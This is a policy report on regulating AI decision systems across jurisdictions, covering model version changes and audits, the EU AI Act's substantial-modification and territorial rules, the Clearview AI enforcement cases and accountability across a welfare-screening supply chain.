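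A change every six weeks is fast but not implausible. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek documented ten releases in nineteen months under the single name "deepseek-chat", about one every two months. The models that Chauvin and colleagues tracked changed much less often. If a system has one component that changes at random at the average rate of those models, about 85% of ten-week audits will finish before the next change. With five components, each changing independently at that rate, the figure drops to about 44%, not counting edited instructions or drift.

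### Pinning a version

An office can avoid the timetable problem by pinning, which means choosing a fixed version, usually a dated one, and staying on it. If it pins version 1 for a year and the audit takes the first ten weeks, the report describes the live model for the remaining 42 weeks. If it waits for the report before going live, the report covers the whole time the pinned version is in use.

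In the example, an office that stays on version 1 for a year misses eight releases, along with any security fixes in them. It could move to each version as soon as the auditors approve it, but with one audit at a time every fix would arrive ten to twenty weeks late. The fix waits up to ten weeks for the current audit to end, then another ten while the auditors examine the version that contains it. For the text-extraction library, the audit isn't worth that delay, because anyone can compare the old and new code and see which weakness the volunteer fixed. If the supplier releases security fixes separately, the office could install them after a quick rerun of settled claims and hold back everything else.

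It is also uncertain how much a pinned model stays the same. Five of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey document a version that customers can pin, but none lets outsiders verify that the model answering today is the one in the published safety report. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months they sent identical requests to six model names, four of them dated versions. Each dated version returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and the codes may differ only because the requests ran on different machines.

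*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used a dated version of GPT-4o as a judge and measured how strongly the judge's verdicts shaped the preferences of an agent that adapts to them. The effect was large in May 2026. In June an identical test found an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs, and the paper concludes that an unannounced update to the model is the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, since a fault in the test could also produce zeros in every run. Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in the same dated version between June and December 2025.

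Pinning probably keeps the weights fixed in most cases, but the filters, servers and software around them can still change, and those changes can do damage even when the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers, went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

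A pinned version can disappear on different dates depending on where the customer bought it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. When its pinned version disappears, the office receives every change it has skipped, all at once.

Average accuracy can hide how many claimants get a different answer after such a forced move. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two small models and found reliable changes on 21% of test questions after a minor update and 28% after a new generation. Some answers improved and others got worse, so overall accuracy rose only modestly. Asking each question once missed 42% of the changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models on essay marking and found that all five version changes altered how severely the model marked, with no consistent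 direction even within one company's family of models. The measured change also depends on the scoring method. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports a version change that lowered scores on a test of following instructions by 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

The EU AI Act's main check comes before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider must assess whether the system conforms to the Act, or have an outside body do so, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment if the system later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters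 its intended purpose. Such a modification can also make someone else the legally responsible provider.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that goes on learning do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The integrator might write that it will retrain the fraud model every quarter and keep the share of honest claims flagged below 4%. How well this protects claimants depends on the limit it chose. Suppose that after one retraining the model flags 20% of honest claims from a town that files 2% of them, and 3% everywhere else. The overall share is 3.3%, so the retraining stays within the plan even though honest claims from the town are nearly seven times as likely as others to be flagged.

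The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, changes that follow it need no new application. The important difference is that FDA staff review the plan before the device reaches patients, whereas under the AI Act many providers assess their own systems, and the limits might not be seen by anyone outside the company until something goes wrong.

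Both arrangements work for changes that the maker plans itself. They work less well for the welfare office's system, because the company in B can replace the model without consulting the integrator. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not specify who must make the change, so replacing the model could count as one. But if the company does not announce the replacement, the integrator may not know that its assessment is out of date.

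How strictly authorities will apply the rule is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission offers a computing-power threshold for general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes made outside the model's weights.

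For agents, Mondaq reports that draft Commission guidelines treat linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless. The assessor would still have to decide which of the 60 combinations to test, and whether the fifth identity checker counts as a substantial modification.

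### One update in three countries

Suppose that in 2028 the integrator sells the same screening product to welfare offices in an EU country, in California and in a country with no rules on changing a system after it has been checked. The company in B then replaces its model, and the share of honest claims that the product flags doubles in all three places.

In the EU country this would probably be a substantial modification, and the integrator would have to repeat its assessment. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, requires model companies to disclose and justify a substantial modification. If the company in B is large enough to be covered, it would have to publish a notice about the model. The act would not require anyone to recheck the screening product, and the third country would not require anyone to do anything.

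The two sets of rules also apply to different kinds of change. A new filter that doubled the number of wrong flags but left the model unchanged could require reassessment in the EU without any notice in California. A large retraining that barely affected benefit claims might require a notice in California but no reassessment in the EU. So neither regulator can treat the absence of a notice or reassessment in the other jurisdiction as evidence that the system is unchanged.

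Strict rules on changing a system can also leave an office exposed to attack for longer, unless they include a fast route for urgent fixes. If the new model repairs a weakness that let claimants lower their scores by hiding text in a form, the third country gets the repair on the first day. The EU office may have to wait for the assessment, and by then people may have learned of the weakness from the other two countries.

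The company in B could respond by running different versions in different countries under one name. Ristea and Mavroudis list this among the ordinary reasons why a name stops identifying a system. A fault that an auditor finds in the EU version may then be absent from the others, or the others may have faults that no auditor has looked for. The company could also release each update first in the country that requires nothing and use the results to prepare its assessment for the EU. Claimants there would bear the risk of the trial, and their welfare office might not know about it.

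## Where a country's law reaches and where it stops

The company in B could use claimants in a country without rules as its test group because most laws cover a foreign developer only if something ties that developer to the country that made the law. Legislators use four such ties. The oldest is presence, which covers a company that has an office, a subsidiary or staff in the country. Offering covers a company that stays abroad but sells into the country, as a toy exporter does. Some laws use effects, which cover conduct abroad that targets or harms people inside the country. The newest tie is use of the output, which applies when the developer and its software both stay abroad and only the result, such as a list of scored claims, enters the country.

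The ties to a country that bring the most developers under its law also leave its officials with the least to seize when a developer refuses to obey. A company with a subsidiary in country A has an office and bank accounts there, while a company whose scores only arrive by email may have nothing there.

### Who the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's reach depends mainly on presence, offering and output. *Article 2*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy, covers deployers established or located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output "is used in the Union". In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the article also covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Selling access over the internet or giving it away in the course of business is enough. Effects on people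 matter less. Better Regulation's copy lists "affected persons" in the EU, who may complain to the authorities, but harm to such a person does not by itself bring a foreign developer under the Act.

Importers and distributors also have duties, so a foreign system on sale in the EU normally has someone there who must check its documentation. The law firm Freshfields calls the distributor role a catch-all because it covers anyone in the supply chain other than the provider and the importer. Neither role exists for general-purpose models.

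If A belonged to the EU, only two of the welfare office's five suppliers would have a clear role under the Act.

| Supplier | Position under the Act | What authorities in A could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, A | Provider of the screening system | Its office, staff and accounts |
| Model company, B | Provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Its EU representative and its sales in the EU |
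| Cloud company, C | No role merely for hosting | Any subsidiary or data centre it has in the EU |
| Labelling firm, D | None | Nothing |
| Volunteer, E | Probably none, since the library is open-source | Nothing |

Without the output rule, a European office could escape the Act by sending its files to an agency in B instead of buying software. The agency would score the files on a system it has never sold in Europe and return a list.

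The rule's reach is less clear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) compares the article with a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act. The article covers systems whose output is used in the EU, whereas the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the agency in B scored the files for a customer in its own country, and that customer passed the list to the office without telling the agency, the article's wording would cover the agency but the recital's would not. Only the article is binding, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

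The Act requires many foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU so that authorities have someone to deal with. Under Article 22, the provider of a high-risk system must do so in writing before it puts the system on the market. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps them available for ten years, and gives them to the authorities on request. If it believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities. Article 54 has a similar rule for general-purpose models, but exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. Authorities can fine a representative for neglecting its own duties under Article 22, but the Act does not make it pay the provider's fines. The arrangement helps with companies that intend to comply, but others can simply not appoint a representative.

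### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so federal agencies apply older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can pursue foreign conduct that is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury inside the country. It can also act against practices that injure people abroad if material conduct took place in the United States. If B were the United States, a claimant in A could therefore complain to the FTC about the model company, but the FTC would not have to act.

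Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws deal with the most powerful models rather than decisions about claimants. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk decision systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

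State officials can also act under more general laws. In October 2026, General Motors reached a $220 million settlement with 36 state attorneys general, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). The states alleged that GM had sold drivers' data without consent to brokers, who sold it to insurers, and that some insurers used it to set premiums. GM admitted no wrongdoing. The case concerned a data feed for decisions about people, and many AI laws barely cover such feeds. But GM is an American company with dealers all over the country, and the states would have found it much harder to pursue a broker in D.

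China relies more on controlling access. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked by technical means. China's personal-information law also covers foreign organisations that analyse the behaviour of people in China. It requires them to have a representative there, and lets the regulator restrict or prohibit the supply of personal information to an organisation that harms Chinese citizens' rights. The regulator can block services and restrict data without the foreign company's cooperation. But blocking a service does not affect data the company already holds.

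The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. Existing regulators apply existing laws, so a foreign developer's legal position depends on the subject. For decisions about people, the main law is the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both versions cover organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the territory or monitor their behaviour there. Monitoring people in the EU does not by itself bring a foreign organisation under the AI Act, which matters in the Clearview AI case below.

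### A country, a stage or a purpose without rules

An unregulated development setting can be an entire country. Country D, where the labelling firm works, may have no AI law, or may have one that no agency enforces. The firm is still bound by its contracts and by any laws D has on fraud and computer crime. However, staff who mislabel past claims out of carelessness, or because a manager tells them to, may break no law in D, and an investigator from A would have no right to see who labelled what.

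Even in a strict country, the law can also exclude some stages of development. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research. As Cooley's *EU AI Act does it affect your organization or not* notes, the Act does not cover AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Article 2(12) removes this exemption for high-risk systems, prohibited uses and systems subject to the Act's transparency duties. China's measures on generative AI also exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

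Exempting early stages is sensible because nobody has yet lost a benefit to an unfinished model, and a duty to document every failed experiment would slow research without protecting anyone. But whatever enters a model during the exempt stage remains there after release. An integrator that puts a high-risk product on the EU market must document where the training data came from and how people labelled it, so the exempt stage does come under some scrutiny later. That scrutiny works only if someone in D kept records during the labelling, which nobody was obliged to do at the time.

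Finally, the rules may exempt a purpose. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Because the use must be exclusive, if a contractor builds a fraud screen for an army's payroll and a welfare office later adopts it, the Act covers the civilian use. But the contractor will have made all the main design choices without having to record them as the Act requires, and may be unable to disclose them. Public authorities often buy from suppliers who also serve armies and intelligence services, so it matters in practice how far a client's exemption protects its supplier. British courts have been considering a version of this question under data-protection law since 2022.

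### Scherer's four features

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) named four features of AI development that would make it hard for governments to regulate AI before it causes harm. Development is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because people working on a single component may be far apart. It is discrete, because people can design the components in different places and at different times without coordinating. It is opaque, because developers can keep the workings of AI secret and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them. Scherer contrasted AI with nuclear power and mass-produced chemicals, which required large, staffed sites, so regulators could easily find out who was creating the danger and where.

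Scherer used scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, as an example of diffuse development. Its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it by April 2015, and on a single day the contributors included people in Switzerland, France, India and the United States. He concluded that any one country's rules for its own citizens might barely affect such a project, and that firms could move development offshore if rules at home became too intrusive. He predicted that many would, but cited no firm that had done so.

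He also gave the opposing argument. Large companies were already buying AI laboratories, and if computing power proved crucial, the main advances would come from a few organisations that regulators could easily identify. Both arguments now hold, the first most clearly for fine-tuning a model that anyone can download and the second for training a leading model from scratch.

| Feature | Training a leading model | Fine-tuning a downloadable model |
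|---|---|---|
| Discreet | Hardly: it takes huge data centres, chips and electricity | Yes: one rented machine can be enough |
| Diffuse | Partly: a single company directs it, with data workers in many countries | Often: volunteers can share the work |
| Discrete | Partly: it uses thousands of outside packages | Yes: others made the base model, perhaps years earlier |
| Opaque | Yes: outsiders see neither the data nor, usually, the model | Partly: the model may be public, but its purpose is hard to read from its weights |

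Training a large model costs far more than fine-tuning one. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. That same year, a Stanford group spent less than $600 turning one of Meta's models into a system that followed instructions. The figures and models are old, but the difference in cost illustrates why a regulator can find the company in B and will probably never hear of a fine-tuning job in D.

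Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original training run cost $100 million, the modifier would have to spend over $33 million at the same prices, more than fifty thousand times the cost of a $600 job. This threshold spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. An integrator that sells the adapted model as a high-risk product still has its own duties for that product.

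Scherer's warning about moving offshore also looks different now. Moving a large data centre to escape a rule is expensive, and firms need scarce chips and a great deal of power wherever they go. They can much more easily move fine-tuning, labelling or their legal seat.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has tested how far a law reaches when the developer has no presence in the territory. Its software collects pictures of faces from the public internet, converts each face into numbers and stores them with links to the source. Clients upload a photograph and receive similar faces. The database holds tens of billions of images, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Austrian privacy group noyb says the company claims more than 60 billion. Police use the matches to decide whom to investigate,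 so a decision system in Indiana may include someone in Athens without their knowledge.

In May 2021 noyb and other groups complained about Clearview AI to regulators in five countries. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* lists the decisions that followed.

| Country | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 March 2022 | €20 million fine |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | Fine of just over £7.5 million |
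| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million fine |
| France | 19 October 2022 | €20 million fine |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | Processing found illegal, no fine |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2024 (published) | €30.5 million fine |

The Dutch regulator made its decision on 16 May 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The four EU fines add up to €90.5 million. noyb puts the total at roughly €100 million, and Vlačihová's Czech article *60 miliard tváří* puts it at €107 million. The higher totals probably include the British fine or penalties for delay. The French order added €100,000 for each day past Clearview's deadline, and the Dutch orders carried penalties of more than €5 million.

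No regulator appears to have collected any of this money. noyb, a party to the dispute, accuses Clearview of ignoring the EU decisions without challenging them, and the authorities of finding no way to enforce them. Vlačihová reports that the Greek authority failed even to serve its decision on the company. The GDPR requires a company in Clearview's position to appoint an EU representative. The Dutch authority counted Clearview's failure to do so as a separate violation, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators.

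Clearview says European law doesn't apply to it. In Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, the company's chief legal officer says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU, and calls the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and ... unenforceable". Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive, argued in 2022 that the company could not tell which people in the database lived in France. A broader worry is that if any country whose residents appear in online photographs may regulate a database, the operator could face well over a hundred sets of rules, some contradictory. The counterargument is that Clearview chose to collect faces from everywhere, and people in those countries had no chance to refuse.

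Regulators have instead looked for people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands using Clearview could expect heavy fines, and began to examine whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that on 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to jail. The complaint was a request to prosecutors, although PPC Land's headline referred to charges. It may pose little risk to an executive who never travels to Europe.

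The United Kingdom is the only place where Clearview has fought a fine in court. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals first, accepted that Clearview fell within the law's territorial scope but ruled that its work for foreign law enforcement lay outside the law's subject matter, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. The Upper Tribunal reversed the subject-matter ruling on 6 October 2025, holding that the exemption covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, such as national security. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the judges stressed that Clearview is a private company, not a foreign state, so it could not claim the exemption merely because foreign police might use its service.

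The tribunal also read "monitoring" broadly. Collecting and sorting pictures by machine for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human watches. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by others, such as its clients. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that the Commissioner won three of four grounds of appeal, and that in December 2025 the tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the case further.

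The Court of Appeal heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have given judgment yet. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, confirms that the case concerns the reach of both the EU and the UK regulations. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions, as told by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner in the case:

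- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients;
- whether the processing escapes the law because it serves foreign states.

If Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, it loses, because it does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company argues that the law covers only those who themselves monitor behaviour, and that capturing and organising images is not monitoring. The Commissioner replies that it is, citing marketing material that offers clients information about "behavioral trends". Clearview's lawyer told the court that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest also worked in law enforcement or national security.

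Even a complete victory would not get the Commissioner £7.5 million. The case would first return to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law. The Commissioner would then have to collect from a company in New York, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Clearview argues in its filings that the deletion order would put it out of business, which suggests that a defeat would still matter. It may fear that a final judgment would scare off customers or investors.

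Regulators have much more power over companies with a local presence. In November 2026 Italy fined Meta €805 million for accessing people's photographs without their explicit consent. Bloomberg's *Italy fines Meta €805 million over unauthorised access to users' photos* (2026) reports that the regulator imposed the penalty on Meta Platforms Ireland, the group's main European subsidiary, which has revenue and staff in the EU. A headline in Karatzas & Partners' *Data Protection, AI & Cybersecurity Brief* (2026) reports a Dutch fine of €824.99 million on Uber over automated decisions. Uber runs its international business from Amsterdam. Either company may reduce or overturn its fine on appeal, but neither can ignore it as a company with no local presence might.

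American courts, which can reach Clearview's money, have been slow too. Several classes of people sued the company there over its use of their photographs. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court threw out their settlement, which offered "meager" benefits to a nationwide class.

The EU's AI Act probably would not have helped the Europeans in Clearview's database. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. But Clearview says it has no EU customers, and if that is true and nobody uses its output in the EU, the Act does not apply to it under Article 2. In principle, the older GDPR has a broader reach in the case of a Dutch resident whose face an American police force searches.

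### Moving away or raising the standard

Depending on costs, companies may respond to strict rules either by moving work to where rules are weak, which is called regulatory arbitrage, or by adopting the strict rules of a large market everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making two. The law professor Anu Bradford named the second response the Brussels effect.

Suppose the integrator earns €5 million a year in a strict country, before spending €1 million to meet the rules there. Following the same rules in its other markets would cost another €0.5 million, while keeping a second, laxer version for those markets would cost €0.8 million, so it will sell the strict version everywhere. If following the rules elsewhere would instead cost €2 million, for example because the rules forbid a profitable use of claim data, it will keep two versions. If meeting the rules in the strict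 country would cost more than the €5 million it earns there, it will leave.

An AI supplier's cost of making a second version depends on which part of the system a rule affects. Training a leading base model twice would be very expensive, so rules about its training data could spread across borders. Rules about filters, instructions or notices probably will not spread, because suppliers can vary these by country at very little cost. On this reasoning, a welfare claimant outside the EU might benefit from European rules on how the company in B trains its model, but not from European rules on when the office must tell people that software scored them.

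The best evidence for arbitrage concerns labour and companies' choice of legal entity. Differences between countries' laws only partly explain why AI companies send labelling to the Global South, because low wages would attract the work even if every country had the same AI law. Data protection offers a clearer example. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook decided to move about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from a contract with its Irish subsidiary to one with its American parent. The service barely changed, but those users lost their claim to European data protection.

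Where a model is trained can also decide which law applies. In its British copyright case against the image-model company Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom. Nothing suggests that Stability chose the training location to avoid British copyright law. The EU has tried to close this gap by requiring anyone who puts a general-purpose model on its market to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.

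There is good evidence for the Brussels effect. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide in 2018. Other governments also copy EU ideas. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on high-impact systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But companies have also treated the EU as a separate market. In 2024 Meta refused to license its image-reading Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU, while offering them to most of the world. This gave people outside the EU no added protection.

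Nobody seems to have counted the firms that moved AI training abroad to avoid AI rules, so the claim that many do so remains unproven. The known cases suggest an easier response. Clearview was already in the United States, so it did not have to move and could just avoid having offices or customers in Europe. Bradford's argument depends on a company wanting access to the strict market, so it helps little in predicting what a supplier like this will do, and not at all with the volunteer in E. For decision systems, big companies moving abroad are less of a risk than small suppliers that strict markets cannot exclude because they never sold there.

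### What waits until 2027 and 2028

The EU's most important rules for decision systems have not yet taken effect. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as welfare, credit and hiring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

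Until then, the Act does not require the integrator to run a risk-management system, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, design the product for human oversight or assess its conformity before selling it. The welfare office does not yet have to follow the Act's rules on monitoring the system or assess its effect on claimants' fundamental rights. A foreign provider of a high-risk system does not yet need an authorised representative under Article 22.

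The AI Act's prohibitions, which include some forms of social scoring, have been in force since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Karatzas & Partners list the EU AI Office's first formal information requests among the developments of October 2026. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, and the Uber fine suggests that regulators are willing to enforce it. But the GDPR protects claimants less when an official makes the final decision, even if that official nearly always follows the score.

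The postponement also gives suppliers a reason to put systems on the market before the duties begin. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If that rule also applies to the new dates, a welfare office that installs its fraud screen in November 2027 could run it until August 2030 before the Act requires anyone to assess it. The company in B might replace the underlying model several times in those years, and whether a replacement would count as a significant design change is as unsettled as the question of substantial modification.

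## Who answers when harm passes through several suppliers

Suppose the company in B replaces its model and the welfare office then refuses benefits to honest people. It is hard to say who should explain the refusals, correct them and pay for the damage, because they result from work that several organisations did separately.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described an earlier version of this difficulty by applying what political theorists call the problem of many hands to computing. Teams build computer systems, often from parts that other teams wrote, so no one person may be fairly to blame for a failure. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, but its manufacturer had also left out safety locks found on earlier machines, tested the machine poorly and at first doubted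 the hospitals' reports.

Victims of the Therac-25 could at least sue a single manufacturer. In the supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe, the work is split among separate organisations, and each keeps control of its part after the sale, which a company that sold software on disks in 1996 could not do.

Each organisation also has an accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. It generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but usually little beyond that. The welfare office knows the integrator and may know the names of the model company and the cloud company, but it probably does not know who labelled the past claims. The company in B knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it to screen benefit claims.

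Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment may be the wrong tool for these systems, since often nobody knows enough about both how a model was made and how people use it. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a chain as short as the welfare office's. The integrator deals with both sides and could combine what they know if its contracts require them to share it.

### Four conditions for holding someone to account

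Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can impose consequences. For that to happen after a harm, four conditions have to hold:

- **Duty.** A law or contract required the actor to behave differently, or makes it pay however it behaved.
- **Knowledge.** The actor knew enough, or could have found out enough, to prevent the harm or explain it.
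- **Control.** The actor could have changed whatever caused the harm.
- **Reach.** Some authority has power over the actor or its assets.

No statute sets out this test. It summarizes issues that different laws handle separately, and is mainly useful for finding which condition is missing in a particular case.

In the first case, the volunteer in E publishes a new release of the text-extraction library that sometimes reads a 7 as a 1. Reference numbers stop matching the tax authority's records, the fraud scores of honest claimants rise, and the office refuses 400 of them. In the second case, the library works, but the company in B retunes its hosted model without announcing it. The model now treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, and the office again refuses 400 honest claimants.

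| Fault | Actor | Duty | Knowledge | Control | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Volunteer, E | No | No | Yes | No |
| Library | Integrator, A | Yes | Only if it tested the release | Yes, it chose to install the release | Yes |
| Library | Welfare office, A | Yes | No | Partly, since officers can overrule a score | Yes |
| Model | Model company, B | Only to the integrator | Of the change, but not of its effect on claims | Yes | Partly, through its sales in A |
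| Model | Integrator, A | Yes | Only if it reruns settled claims | Little, beyond changing supplier | Yes |
| Model | Welfare office, A | Yes | No | Partly, since officers can overrule a score | Yes |

The volunteer meets only one of the four conditions, but the integrator may still be responsible for the library fault. It could have kept the old release while testing the new one on scanned forms with known contents. A court could reasonably decide that the integrator should have done so, which would satisfy the knowledge condition.

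The model fault is harder to deal with because the integrator owes the duty but the company in B controls the model. A court can still make the integrator pay, and the cost may lead it to find a supplier that announces its changes. But the integrator cannot stop the company in B from replacing the model again, and that company has little reason to behave differently unless it loses customers.

A refused claimant can get the benefit back without working out which supplier was responsible, because the office is answerable for its own decision and most welfare systems allow an appeal. The appeal body will usually consider whether the claimant was entitled to the money, which it can decide without finding out why the software raised the score. But if 100 of the 400 refused claimants appeal and win, the other 300 stay refused, and the fault may keep causing new refusals.

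Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that anyone answers for the harm soon. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged tax data to claim debts from people on benefits. The government ran the scheme itself and had the duty and the control. Before the scheme began, the government's internal lawyers had advised that the method might not be lawful. The government did not concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019, about four years after the first debts.

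### When two suppliers each cause all of the harm

In the earlier example of a library and a model that fail together, the library's reading errors raise the number of flagged honest claims from 300 to 570 in 10,000, so they appear to cause 270 extra flags.

But the model is equally responsible by the same reasoning. If the company in B had trained it to ignore mismatched numbers, it would have flagged the usual 3% of misread claims too, and the total would again have been 300. Because each supplier could have prevented all 270 extra flags, adding up what each one caused gives 540, twice the harm that occurred. Each supplier can also truthfully say that the other could have prevented the extra flags and that its own part worked as documented.

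A familiar approach is for courts to hold each contributor liable to the victim for the whole amount and let the contributors settle their shares afterwards. The victim then doesn't have to prove who caused which part of the harm, when the harm may not be divisible. This works only if the victim can identify at least one contributor that has money and that an authority can reach. In the example, that is the integrator.

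### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its provider. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If welfare officers began pasting claims into a general-purpose chatbot and acting on the fraud scores it produced, their office could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on duties it has no means of meeting.

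Once someone else becomes the provider of a particular system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider, but must give the new one the information and technical access it can reasonably expect. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of service, even if it has good reason to think that customers ignore that sentence.

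In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed Act for making actors several steps downstream answer for training and testing they never controlled, while placing no obligations on the developer. They feared this would encourage companies to claim compliance they could not achieve. The final Act meets part of the objection. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for firms that build on them, though many open-source models are exempt. The integrator should therefore get information from the company in B, but it will not learn from the documentation how a change affects benefit claims.

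Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools, services and components to set out in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. If labelling counts as such a service, the integrator would need such an agreement with the firm in D. Authorities in A could check whether the integrator had one, but could not make the firm in D honour it.

Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This covers the volunteer in E. The exemption is sensible because many volunteers would stop publishing if every commercial user could demand paperwork from them, and because the integrator can read the code itself. But it leaves the integrator responsible for a component that comes with no guarantees. Article 25 is in the high-risk part of the Act,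 so in practice these arrangements matter from December 2027.

### Compensation in the EU

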